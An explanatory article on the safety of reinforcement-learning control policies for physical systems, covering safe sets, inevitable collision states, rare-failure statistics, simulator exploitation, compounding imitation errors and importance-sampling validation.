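# Reinforcement learning policies for controlling physical systems: safety constraints and behaviour outside the tested range

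## What is a learned control policy, and what does safety mean for it?

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes about a physical system to the action it takes next. Engineers have long written such rules by hand for thermostats, autopilots and chemical plants. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer instead tries out actions, usually in a simulator, scores the results, and adjusts the rule to raise the scores. The resulting rule is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and an engineer who reads those numbers learns very little about what the machine will do in a particular situation.

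A learned control policy moves mass or heat, or changes pressure, and its next action cannot always undo the last one. Much of what control engineers mean by "safety" comes from that fact.

### The feedback loop

Learned or not, a feedback controller runs the same loop. Sensors measure the system, the controller computes an action from the measurements, the system moves, and the sensors measure again. A car's cruise control does this with speed and throttle. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write one turn of the loop as

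x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here k counts the turns. The state x(k) holds the quantities that determine how the system will move next, such as position and speed. The action u(k) is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor torque or a valve opening. The disturbance w(k) covers everything else that affects the motion, such as a gust or a slope. Schoellig and colleagues also include model error in it. The function f describes how the physics turns these three into the next state. The policy π chooses the action based on the current state: u(k) = π(x(k)).

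Real sensors add noise and rarely measure the whole state, so a learned policy often receives more than the current readings. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) distinguish the physical state of a chemical plant from the "state" the learning algorithm uses, which may also include earlier measurements and actions.

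### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

The designer starts by writing a reward, a number r(x, u) that scores each step. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

E[ r(x(0), u(0)) + γ·r(x(1), u(1)) + γ²·r(x(2), u(2)) + … ]

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over everything random, including the disturbances.

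Training begins with a network whose numbers, θ, are more or less arbitrary. The algorithm runs the loop many times and records states, actions and rewards. It uses these records to estimate which small change to θ would raise the expected total reward, makes that change, and runs the loop again. Many current methods also train a second network to predict future reward, which steadies the updates. All of them need some exploration, meaning actions the current policy would not have picked, because an algorithm cannot score an action it never tries.

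Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard exercise, swinging up a pole hinged to a small cart and balancing it. The controller can push left, push right or do nothing. The reward is the product of three factors, which are highest when the pole is upright, when the cart is in the middle of its track, and when the pole turns slowly. After enough trial and error, the policy swings the pole up quickly and keeps it upright, though performance sometimes worsens temporarily during training, partly because of random exploratory actions. The designers want the cart to stay on its track, and they express this mainly through a lower reward near the ends, though a run also stops once the cart leaves the track.

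The trial and error can take place on the real machine or in a simulator, which is the usual choice in robotics. In offline RL, the algorithm instead learns from a fixed record of past operation, without running any trials. This suits a plant where experiments are dangerous, but the record has no data on conditions that never arose under the old controllers.

Most of the policies discussed here come from model-free RL, which does not learn a model of the system's dynamics. The name is slightly misleading. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that many successful model-free applications trained in a simulator, which is itself a model. Once deployed, the policy no longer uses the simulator. Its network maps observations to actions and need not check what those actions will lead to.

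In their overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic". One reason is that the objective is an average. Suppose a delivery robot earns one extra point per trip by taking corners fast, loses 100 points when it tips over, and tips over on one fast trip in 200. It loses half a point per trip on average from falls but gains a full point from speed, so the policy that maximizes this reward takes corners fast and sometimes tips over. A penalty of 1,000 points would make slow cornering the better policy, but the designer can't know that 1,000 is enough without knowing how often the robot falls. The algorithm has the same problem because it estimates the average from samples, and Reiter and colleagues note that large but rare penalties are particularly hard to learn.

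Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls a policy trained with a negative reward for breaking a limit "safety-informed" at best, not safe, because the penalty encourages good behaviour but leaves every bad action available. A system that has succeeded in a million trials can still fail in the next one if nobody has proved that it stays within its limits. Model-free policies may still perform well, but any guarantee has to come from something added to the learning.

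### The conventional alternatives

A conventional controller is one whose rule engineers designed. Four kinds come up again and again.

A **PID controller** computes the error between the measured value and its target, and corrects the action by a weighted sum of the present error (P), the accumulated error (I) and the error's rate of change (D). Engineers tune it only by choosing these three weights. It cannot directly enforce a limit such as a maximum temperature, so, as Brandner and Lucia explain, engineers can only tune it to make reaching the limit unlikely.

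**Model predictive control (MPC)** uses a model of the system while it runs. At every step, it searches for the sequence of actions that the model predicts will minimise an objective function over the next N steps without violating a constraint. It applies only the first action, then repeats the search from the new measurement.

**If-then logic** is a sequence of conditions and settings. Brandner and Lucia give a recipe for operating a tank: start the feed pump, wait until the level reaches a set value, stop the pump and hold for a set time, open the outlet valve, and wait until the level has fallen.

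An **interlock** blocks an operation until a condition holds, but it does not steer the system. For example, it can keep a machine from starting while its guard is open.

PID controllers dominate the lowest layer of plant automation, according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), and many RL proposals adjust them rather than replace them. In a comparison they call simplified, Reiter and colleagues rate constraint handling as inherent in MPC and hard to achieve in RL, and rate RL as poor at generalising outside its training conditions. But MPC's guarantee applies to its model of the plant, and the optimisation has to finish before the next action is due. Brandner and Lucia describe chemical processes whose models are too complex for the optimisation to finish in time, which is one reason batch plants still run on hand-tuned recipes.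 A trained network does its heavy computation during training, so it can choose actions quickly, and its training simulator may contain abrupt switches and logic that an optimiser could not handle. These advantages explain why engineers accept RL's lack of a guarantee.

### A cart and a wall

A small example makes the safety terms exact. A cart rolls straight towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d metres and its speed towards the wall is v metres per second, so its state is the pair (d, v). Every 0.1 seconds the controller sets an acceleration u anywhere between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +5 m/s² (full acceleration towards the wall). With no disturbance, the general model becomes

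v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1·u(k)

d(k+1) = d(k) − 0.1·v(k) − 0.005·u(k)

A constraint is a limit on states or actions that the system must never break. The cart has one constraint on its state, d ≥ 0, and one on its action, a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² in either direction.

Now suppose the cart is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. The condition d ≥ 0 still holds, but the cart needs 10 metres to stop, because full braking takes two seconds at an average speed of 5 m/s. Even if it brakes fully from this moment, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s.

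In robotics, this situation is called an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, taking into account the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. The textbook passage *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, and adds that the region of such states grows dramatically with speed. With the cart's brakes, stopping from 100 km/h would take about 77 metres. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) treats a state as free of inevitable collision if the aircraft can fly a path from it that never meets the terrain, such as a circle it can repeat indefinitely.

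For the cart, the stopping distance at speed v is v²/(2·5) = v²/10. The distance left over after a full stop is its safety margin:

b = d − v²/10

The cart is safe while b ≥ 0. At v = 10 the stopping distance is 10 metres, so b = 2 at d = 12 and b = −2 at d = 8. If the cart is standing still or rolling away from the wall, it doesn't need to brake, and the condition is just d ≥ 0. Kim derives the condition b ≥ 0 for any braking limit and uses it to argue that position alone cannot describe safety for a machine with inertia. Control theorists call suitable functions like b control barrier functions.

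### The safe set and forward invariance

The safe set is the set of states from which some available sequence of actions keeps every constraint satisfied from then on. For the approaching cart, it is the set of states with b ≥ 0. One step of full braking lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s and shortens the distance to the wall by 0.1·v − 0.025 metres. The stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, from v²/10 to (v − 0.5)²/10, so b does not change. A cart with b ≥ 0 can therefore keep b ≥ 0 by braking fully at every step until it stops.

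A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Schoellig and colleagues take this as the central notion of safety, and distinguish it from control invariance, which only requires that in every state of the set some permitted action keeps the system there. The braking argument shows that the set b ≥ 0 is control invariant, which is a property of the cart and its brakes. Whether the set is also forward invariant depends on what the learned policy does in each of those states, since a policy that accelerates at the wrong moment can drive the cart out of the set.

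The state d = 12, v = 10 shows how little that can take. One step later, the cart is in one of these positions:

| Action for 0.1 s | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Margin b (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 9.5 | 11.025 | 2.00 |
| No acceleration | 10.0 | 11.000 | 1.00 |
| Full acceleration | 10.5 | 10.975 | −0.05 |

After a single step of full acceleration, the cart can no longer stop in time. How hard it hits the wall depends on how soon it brakes. If it brakes fully from then on, it hits at about 0.7 m/s, and if it accelerates for one more step first, it hits at 4.7 m/s. A critical state is one in which a single wrong action can lead to serious harm. At speed v, one step of full acceleration uses up 0.2·v + 0.05 metres of the margin b, so if b is smaller than that, one step can leave the cart unable to stop in time. At d = 100 and the same speed, the same action would use up the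 same two metres, but from a margin of 90, and the cart could still stop easily.

Some systems never pose this problem, but Kim warns against taking reassurance from them. A robot arm that follows speed commands almost instantly can be modelled as having no inertia, so a command of zero stops it wherever it is. Every state that satisfies the constraints is then safe, as long as nothing else moves. Kim finds that some published demonstrations of "safe" robot policies use only such models, while the accompanying theory is presented as covering machines with momentum. It is also a mistake to assume that a safe action exists. Kim's counterexample is a cart that is already at the wall and moving into it at the speed of light. A theorem that assumes some controller keeps the system safe would certify even this cart as safe.

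Disturbances make the safe set smaller. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) defines the "viability kernel" as the largest set of states from which the constraints can hold under any disturbance within the assumed limits. This set is often hard to compute exactly for a complex system, so engineers use a smaller invariant set that they can find. The cart's safe set is easy to compute because the cart's state has two numbers and the set's formula fits on one line.

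### The tested range

The formula also assumes particular physical conditions. The 10 in v²/10 is twice the braking limit of 5 m/s², so b describes this cart with this load and these brakes on a dry floor. The tested range is the set of conditions that training and testing covered, including loads, weather, wear and sensor faults. The safe set contains only states, while the tested range also includes the conditions that affect how the system moves from one state to the next. If the floor has been oiled, a cart can be outside its tested range even at a distance and speed it has passed through thousands of times.

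The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term "operational design domain" for the set of operating conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. Stefani (2026) reports that the agency's current guidelines require an applicant to demonstrate that the domain is complete, meaning that verification covered all the relevant conditions inside it. Stefani objects that in practice the domain is often little more than a list, and writing the list does not demonstrate that tests have covered it. Coverage is difficult because ten conditions with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, even for a single starting state.

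## Why can a policy that rarely errs still be dangerous?

Developers cannot test every combination of conditions, so they usually summarise the tests they did run in one figure, such as the share of wrong decisions. A policy can score very well on this figure and still be dangerous, because a robot's wrong action in an empty hall counts the same as one just in front of a wall.

### Expected harm is a sum over states

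Suppose a policy makes N decisions. The harm to expect from them is

H = N · Σ p(s)·e(s)·c(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. Here p(s) is the share of decisions that fall in state s, e(s) is the probability of a wrong action there, and c(s) is the average harm that follows from one. The average error rate is only Σ p(s)·e(s). It leaves out c(s), so it gives no hint of whether errors are likely in the same states where they are expensive. For self-driving cars, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* uses a shorter version, P(A) = Σ P(A|x)·P(x), in which A is an accident and x is the driving situation.

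A policy that makes ten decisions a second for 1,000 hours makes 36 million decisions. At an error rate of one in a million, it makes 36 errors on average. Suppose 0.1% of the decisions, or 36,000, fall in critical states.

| | Errors fall evenly | Half of all errors fall in critical states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 36 | 36 |
| Expected errors in critical states | 0.036 | 18 |
| Error rate in critical states | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
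| Error rate in all other states | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Operating hours per dangerous error | about 28,000 | about 56 |

The two policies have the same average error rate, but the second makes 500 times as many dangerous errors. The second policy is better than the first in 99.9% of its decisions. There are several reasons to expect real policies to resemble the second more than the first.

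### The curse of rarity

A machine that works well spends little time in danger, so its training data contain few dangerous moments. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that this rarity is the main obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning.

Liu and Feng's argument concerns the gradient, which the algorithm estimates from a batch of samples at each training step to decide how to change the network's numbers. Suppose that only critical samples carry information about safety, and that normal samples contribute nothing on average but still add noise. Let ρ be the share of critical samples. If a normal sample's contribution is typically as large as a critical one's, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the algorithm left out the normal samples' contributions. If ρ is 0.1%, the variance is at least 1,000 times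 as large, and the algorithm needs about 1,000 times as much data to reach the same precision. Liu and Feng say the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as the negative logarithm of ρ, so this is the same 1/ρ growth.

The assumption about equal noise is most plausible early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random. The theorem is an argument about why learning is hard, and doesn't measure how any particular car behaves. Liu and Feng report that in perception, the part of the car that recognises objects, normal data often outnumber safety-critical data by more than a million to one. They say existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

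The problem also gets worse as the policy improves. A cart that has learned to brake early rarely comes near the edge of its safe set, so later training rarely corrects what it would do there. Adding crash records isn't enough. Liu and Feng (2022), in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the algorithm also needs near misses, because it has to compare actions that led to a crash with actions that averted one. Developers can start simulated runs in critical states, but finding those states is hard.

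### Sharp boundaries and the pull towards them

At the edge of the safe set, the right action changes abruptly. A cart that needs to arrive quickly should accelerate fully while it has room to spare and brake fully once it has none. A typical neural network is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from +5 to −5 m/s² and must pass through zero, where the cart coasts. The less data there is near the boundary, the wider this transition can be. If the cart has 12 metres left and is moving at 10 m/s, two steps of coasting use up its whole margin, and after a third it can no longer stop in time.

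Optimisation tends to move the machine towards this boundary. Suppose the cart starts at rest 20 metres from the wall, and the designer rewards it for reaching the wall and stopping there as quickly as possible. The fastest safe run accelerates fully for two seconds, which brings the cart to 10 m/s at 10 metres, and then brakes fully for two seconds. Full braking leaves the margin b unchanged, so b stays at zero throughout the second half of the run. The cart therefore makes 20 of its 40 decisions with no margin, compared with 0.1% in the example above. If the brakes are 5% weaker than the simulator assumed, the cart hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s, even though the policy made no errors by the simulator's standards.

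The frequencies p(s) therefore depend on the policy as well as the task, and a reward for speed or efficiency can raise them where c(s) is high. Training that penalises risk as well as poor performance can partly counteract this.

### Exploiting flaws in the simulator

If a flaw in the simulated physics yields extra reward, training moves the policy towards exploiting it, just as it would towards a real improvement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes about this from researchers who evolve virtual creatures. One simulator calculated motion by Euler's method, which moves objects forward in short time steps and treats their speed as constant within each one. This worked well for typical motion, but the evolutionary search found edge cases that the simulator handled poorly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the differences between simulated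 and real robots, warns that policies that score well because of modelling errors can endanger a real robot and anyone near it.

This can happen even without a gross bug in the simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that optimisation produces overrated policies even if the errors in the simulator's physical parameters average out to zero. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the simulator scores each one point too high or one point too low, independently and with equal probability. The higher score is one point too high in three cases out of four and one point too low in the fourth, so on average it is half a point too high. Muratore and colleagues call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias, and it can be larger in training, which compares far more than two candidates.

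Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained policies for a robotic fish in a simulator where the force on the tail depends only on its current speed. In real water, the force also depends on eddies from earlier strokes. The tail's speed is proportional to the stroke's amplitude times its frequency, so a small, fast flutter produces the same simulated thrust as a large, slow stroke. A policy that commanded the motor directly settled on the flutter. Capping the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy made the strokes smaller and faster.

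Maloney and colleagues had checked their simulator against the real fish for tail beats between 1 and 4 Hz. Only 44% of the fluttering policy's tail-velocity power was below 4 Hz, so they could not tell whether the predicted thrust was right. They never ran this policy on the real fish, and it might have swum well. In the pool, they instead used a policy that could only set the parameters of a rhythm generator with a capped frequency. In simulation, 97% of this policy's power was below 4 Hz.

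Some developers replace the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined one such network for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The recording published with it covers 10,000 steps and contains no falls. Singh trained 18 copies of the network further on new data, and all 18 then predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. The original had produced policies that walked, but policies trained inside 13 of the copies failed when Singh tested them in a separate physics model. In this test, lower average prediction error did not indicate a safer policy. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh built the test model by hand and used no hardware.

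### Disturbances that do two kinds of damage

Oil on the floor makes the cart harder to stop, and a policy trained on a dry floor has learned the wrong time to brake for these conditions. If the oil halves the braking limit to 2.5 m/s², a cart 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s needs 20 metres to stop. The dry-floor formula still gives a margin of +2 metres, but the true margin is −8 metres, and the cart hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s even if it brakes fully and immediately.

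In the harm sum, the same event raises both e(s) and c(s). Better physics models have limited benefit because models are often least reliable near the machine's physical limits. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) note in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* that car tyre models lose accuracy when the tyres are about to lose their grip, which is also when the driver most needs to predict the car's behaviour.

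### Where learned controllers fail in tests

Chandra Shekar and colleagues studied the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Their controller, G-Maneuver, uses a schedule of commands rather than a standard RL network. Language-model agents tuned this schedule over repeated simulated trials, including the speed and heading at which the controller switches from one phase to the next. The controller cannot undo a switch that comes too early or too late. Its reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting state.

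The team then ran 1,152 simulated trials, varying the weather, the waiting time before the start and the switching points. The car turned to within 10 degrees of 180 in 215 trials, but in 20 of those it was still spinning or sliding at the end. That left 195 acceptable trials, or 16.9%. In 299 trials the car turned less than 30 degrees.

The drop is weaker evidence against the controller than it seems. Moving the switching points changed part of what the controller had learned, so bad weather accounts for only some of the failures. The grid also counts every combination once, however rare it is on real roads. The results show that e(s) varies greatly between conditions, but 16.9% can't be converted into a failure rate for normal use without p(s).

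Failures also cluster in tests of robots that handle objects. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra directed one of two learned policies through 510 test episodes. It failed with both policies in 164 of them. The shared failure rate was 81% (65 of 80 episodes) on four tasks that demand high precision and 23% on the rest. With either policy, losing hold of an object was the deciding factor in more than 100 of the shared failures. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tested policies on a robot arm, also found systematic failures. It found that policies with similar success rates can differ considerably in how they fail and whether they recover.

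### How one error leads to more

A wrong action changes the states that come after it. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) describes a robot that pushes a drawer shut while grasping something, leaving its arm in a position that none of its drawer-opening policies can handle. Dropping an object can also leave a robot in a state its policy can't handle if nobody dropped anything in the demonstrations.

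The best-known analysis of this problem concerns imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the probability of an error per step in the states that the expert visits, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the first error takes the policy into unfamiliar states, and it then errs at every remaining step. A first error at step t leads to T − t + 1 errors in total, and its probability is at most ε, so the expected number of errors is at most

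ε·(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε·T(T + 1)/2 ≤ ε·T²

At ten decisions a second, a 100-second task has 1,000 steps (T). If the error rate per step (ε) is one in a million and errors have no effect on later steps, a run would contain an average of 0.001 errors. If errors can lead to more errors, the upper bound on that average is εT², which is 1 in this case. Making the task ten times as long makes εT² 100 times as high. But no run can contain more than T errors, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and εT².

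This is a worst case, but some problems reach it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also identified when the extra cost grows more slowly. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most u·T·ε. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. In this bound, however, ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself reaches. To lower this error rate, Ross and colleagues let the policy act, asked the expert for the right action in each state it reached, and retrained the policy on all the data collected so far.

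When a machine's actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, an imitator's error can grow faster than the square of the task length T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems that settle down by themselves after a push and have a smooth expert controller, but in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with T. The recorded data fit two possible systems, and the expert behaviour that stabilises one destabilises the other. In a simulation of one such system, taking no action eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The result also applies to offline RL. The exponential growth can disappear if the expert's data are varied enough or if the policy commits to several actions at a time.

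Trial-and-error RL has an advantage here, because training takes the policy into the states that its own mistakes lead to. This only helps with mistakes whose consequences the simulator models accurately.

### When feedback corrects errors

Most errors do no harm, which is largely why learned controllers work. If the cart accelerates by mistake for one step at 100 metres and 10 m/s, the policy receives the new distance and speed a tenth of a second later and can brake. It would take 27 such steps in a row to make stopping impossible, but only one at 12 metres.

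The swimming fish coped well with errors and disturbances. Maloney and colleagues never exposed the policy to outside forces during training, but when they spun the fish round in the pool, prodded it with a stick and stirred the water, it still came within 20 centimetres of the target in 7 of 8 trials. They explain that the policy receives the direction and distance to the target, so a push only gives it a larger offset to correct, and the rhythm generator keeps its response within a familiar range. The team placed the targets by hand, so 7 out of 8 is not an estimate of reliability.

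A policy can also recover from mistakes even if its training demonstrations contained no recoveries. The household robot in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) learned from such demonstrations, yet it often tries again after a mistake, sometimes with the other arm, and often succeeds. It does so more readily than an earlier version trained on 50 tasks. This is evidence against the worst case in Ross and Bagnell's bound, in which a policy never recovers.

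Feedback can correct an error only if the machine is still in its safe set afterwards and the policy acts correctly in its new state before further errors use up the remaining margin. Errors often come in runs, because states a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a network that picks the wrong action in one will probably pick it in the next. Thirty-six errors in 1,000 hours could be 36 separate slips, almost all of them harmless, or a single lapse of 3.6 seconds, which is long enough to wreck the cart even from 100 metres away. A faulty sensor can cause such a lapse. If it reports the wall as 20 metres further away than it is, every distance the policy receives is wrong by the same amount, so feedback does not correct the error.

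## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be found and counted?

A policy that makes one dangerous error every 56 hours on average is easy to catch, because a week of continuous testing has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one. Showing that a policy makes only one every 28,000 hours is much harder, because testers must draw conclusions from long periods without failures. They can either test for long enough that the absence of failures is convincing, or change the test so that failures happen more often.

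### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs. The chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean record is good evidence against that value. The largest p that the record does not rule out is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

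p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 100. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of such a trial should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Readers of robot test results should ask the same question, because a robot's log may record only some of its failures.

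Supporting a claim of at most one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure, or some 340 years on one machine. A hundred machines could do it in three and a half years. A policy that fails once per million hours on average has only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28 million hours. A test that allows one failure must last about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim.

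All this assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand reruns of one starting state in a simulator with no randomness count as one run. Strictly speaking, retraining also resets the count, because the earlier failure-free runs tested the old network.

### How far a car would have to drive

In the best-known application to road vehicles, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how many miles of test-driving are needed to show that self-driving cars are safe. Its benchmark was the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

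| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than human drivers really is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

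The top row uses the rule of three. For the middle row, the typical random error in a rate estimated from x failures is about 1/√x of the rate, so a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires data that include (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The bottom row assumes that testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The required distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a car only 5% better than human drivers.

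Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet has 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion, but only a month to cover the 1.6 million. Test-driving before a car goes on sale can therefore provide some evidence about ordinary crashes but almost none about deaths. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, but this would put 10,000 unproven cars on public roads.

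Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because the calculations assume that the benchmark for human drivers is known exactly. That benchmark is an estimate and changes over time. In 1994, the death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

### Importance sampling

Simulators can run faster than real time without hurting anyone, but demonstrating airliner-level safety still takes a huge number of runs, as Arief (2025) notes in the slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*. Drawing on *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* by Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), Arief distinguishes three goals: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. Importance sampling is used for the third.

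Take the cart again. Suppose it can cope with oil on the floor, and with a distance sensor that reads slightly too long, but hits the wall if both occur in the same run. Each occurs in one run in 1,000, independently of the other, so the cart crashes in one run in a million. Ordinary testing would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes. Importance sampling needs about 10,000:

1. Write down the real distribution P(x), the probability of each set of conditions x.
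2. Choose a test distribution Q(x) that makes dangerous conditions more common. Here, the testers oil the floor in one run in ten and falsify the sensor reading in one run in ten, so both occur in one run in 100.
3. Draw n runs from Q and record which of them fail.
4. Give each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x). For the cart this is (0.001/0.1)·(0.001/0.1), or 1/10,000.
5. Add up the weights and divide by n.

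In 10,000 runs the cart crashes about 100 times. Their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of one in a million. Because all the weights are equal, the random error is about 1/√100, or 10%.

The method works because each x turns up with probability Q(x) and counts P(x)/Q(x) times, and the product is P(x). It needs Q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can occur, but meeting this weak condition doesn't make a single test reliable. Suppose the cart also crashes when a wheel comes loose, which happens in one run in a million and brings the true crash rate to two in a million. The testers didn't think to make loose wheels more common. In 10,000 runs there is a 99% chance that no wheel comes loose, and the testers then report a crash rate of one in a million, with a random error of 10%. In the other 1% of cases they see a loose wheel, give that crash a weight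 of about 1, and report a rate more than fifty times too high. The average over many such tests is exactly right, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased", but almost every single test gives half the true rate, with an error bar too small to reveal the mistake.

### Learning from weaker policies

The cart's testers knew that oil and a bad sensor were dangerous. With a neural network, testers have to find out which conditions to make more common in tests, and the network may fail too rarely to provide examples. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) addressed this by studying earlier versions of the same policy, saved during training, which failed more often.

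They trained a second network to predict f(x), the probability that the policy fails from starting conditions x. The network was also told how far the policy's training had progressed. This needed few extra runs, since training had already produced the data. To find a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted f(x), and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, which draws starting conditions from a chosen distribution Q(x) instead of the usual distribution P(x) and reweights the results to correct for the difference. They proved that the random error is smallest if Q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f(x), assuming that f is known. Because of the square root, some runs still start from conditions that look fairly safe.

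The tests used two standard tasks. In one, a policy drove a simulated car round randomly shaped tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. In the other, a policy kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell.

| Runs needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
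| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five separately trained policies, and those for estimating the failure rate apply at 95% confidence. The humanoid was trained on just under 300,000 runs. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 runs to have a 95% chance of showing at least one fall. A team that used as many runs for testing as for training could therefore have seen no falls and concluded that the policy never falls.

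Guidance helped far more with finding failures than with counting them. For the humanoid, the search found a fall about 3,100 times faster, but the rate estimate took only 34 times fewer runs. A search needs only one fall, while an estimate has to cover every way of falling in roughly the right proportion. Uesato and colleagues could check the estimates because their simulators needed little compute. They ran the humanoid 20 million times at random to establish its true failure rate.

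They also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For one of the humanoid policies, this search found no failures, although the policy still fell when started in other positions. It had learned to handle the old cases without learning to stand reliably. A developer who adds failures to the training data and then tests the new policy on those same cases can therefore miss the failures that remain.

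The approach relies on a strong policy failing in ways related to those of its weaker predecessors. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the second network has no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will then often underestimate the failure rate. To guard against this, they suggest also running ordinary random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

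### Surrounding a car with difficult traffic

A car's safety depends on what other drivers do throughout a trip as well as on how the trip starts, so the number of possible conditions is enormous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to the manoeuvres of the surrounding cars. These simulated cars mostly drove like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments a neural network made one of them more likely to do something awkward, such as cutting in. The team tracked how much more likely the network had made each manoeuvre and weighted the crashes to correct for this.

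The curse of rarity hindered the training of this network, so Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They identified the critical moments by estimating the chance of a crash in the next second or so. In a preliminary exercise that aimed only to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the rest succeeded, while ordinary RL on the full data made no progress.

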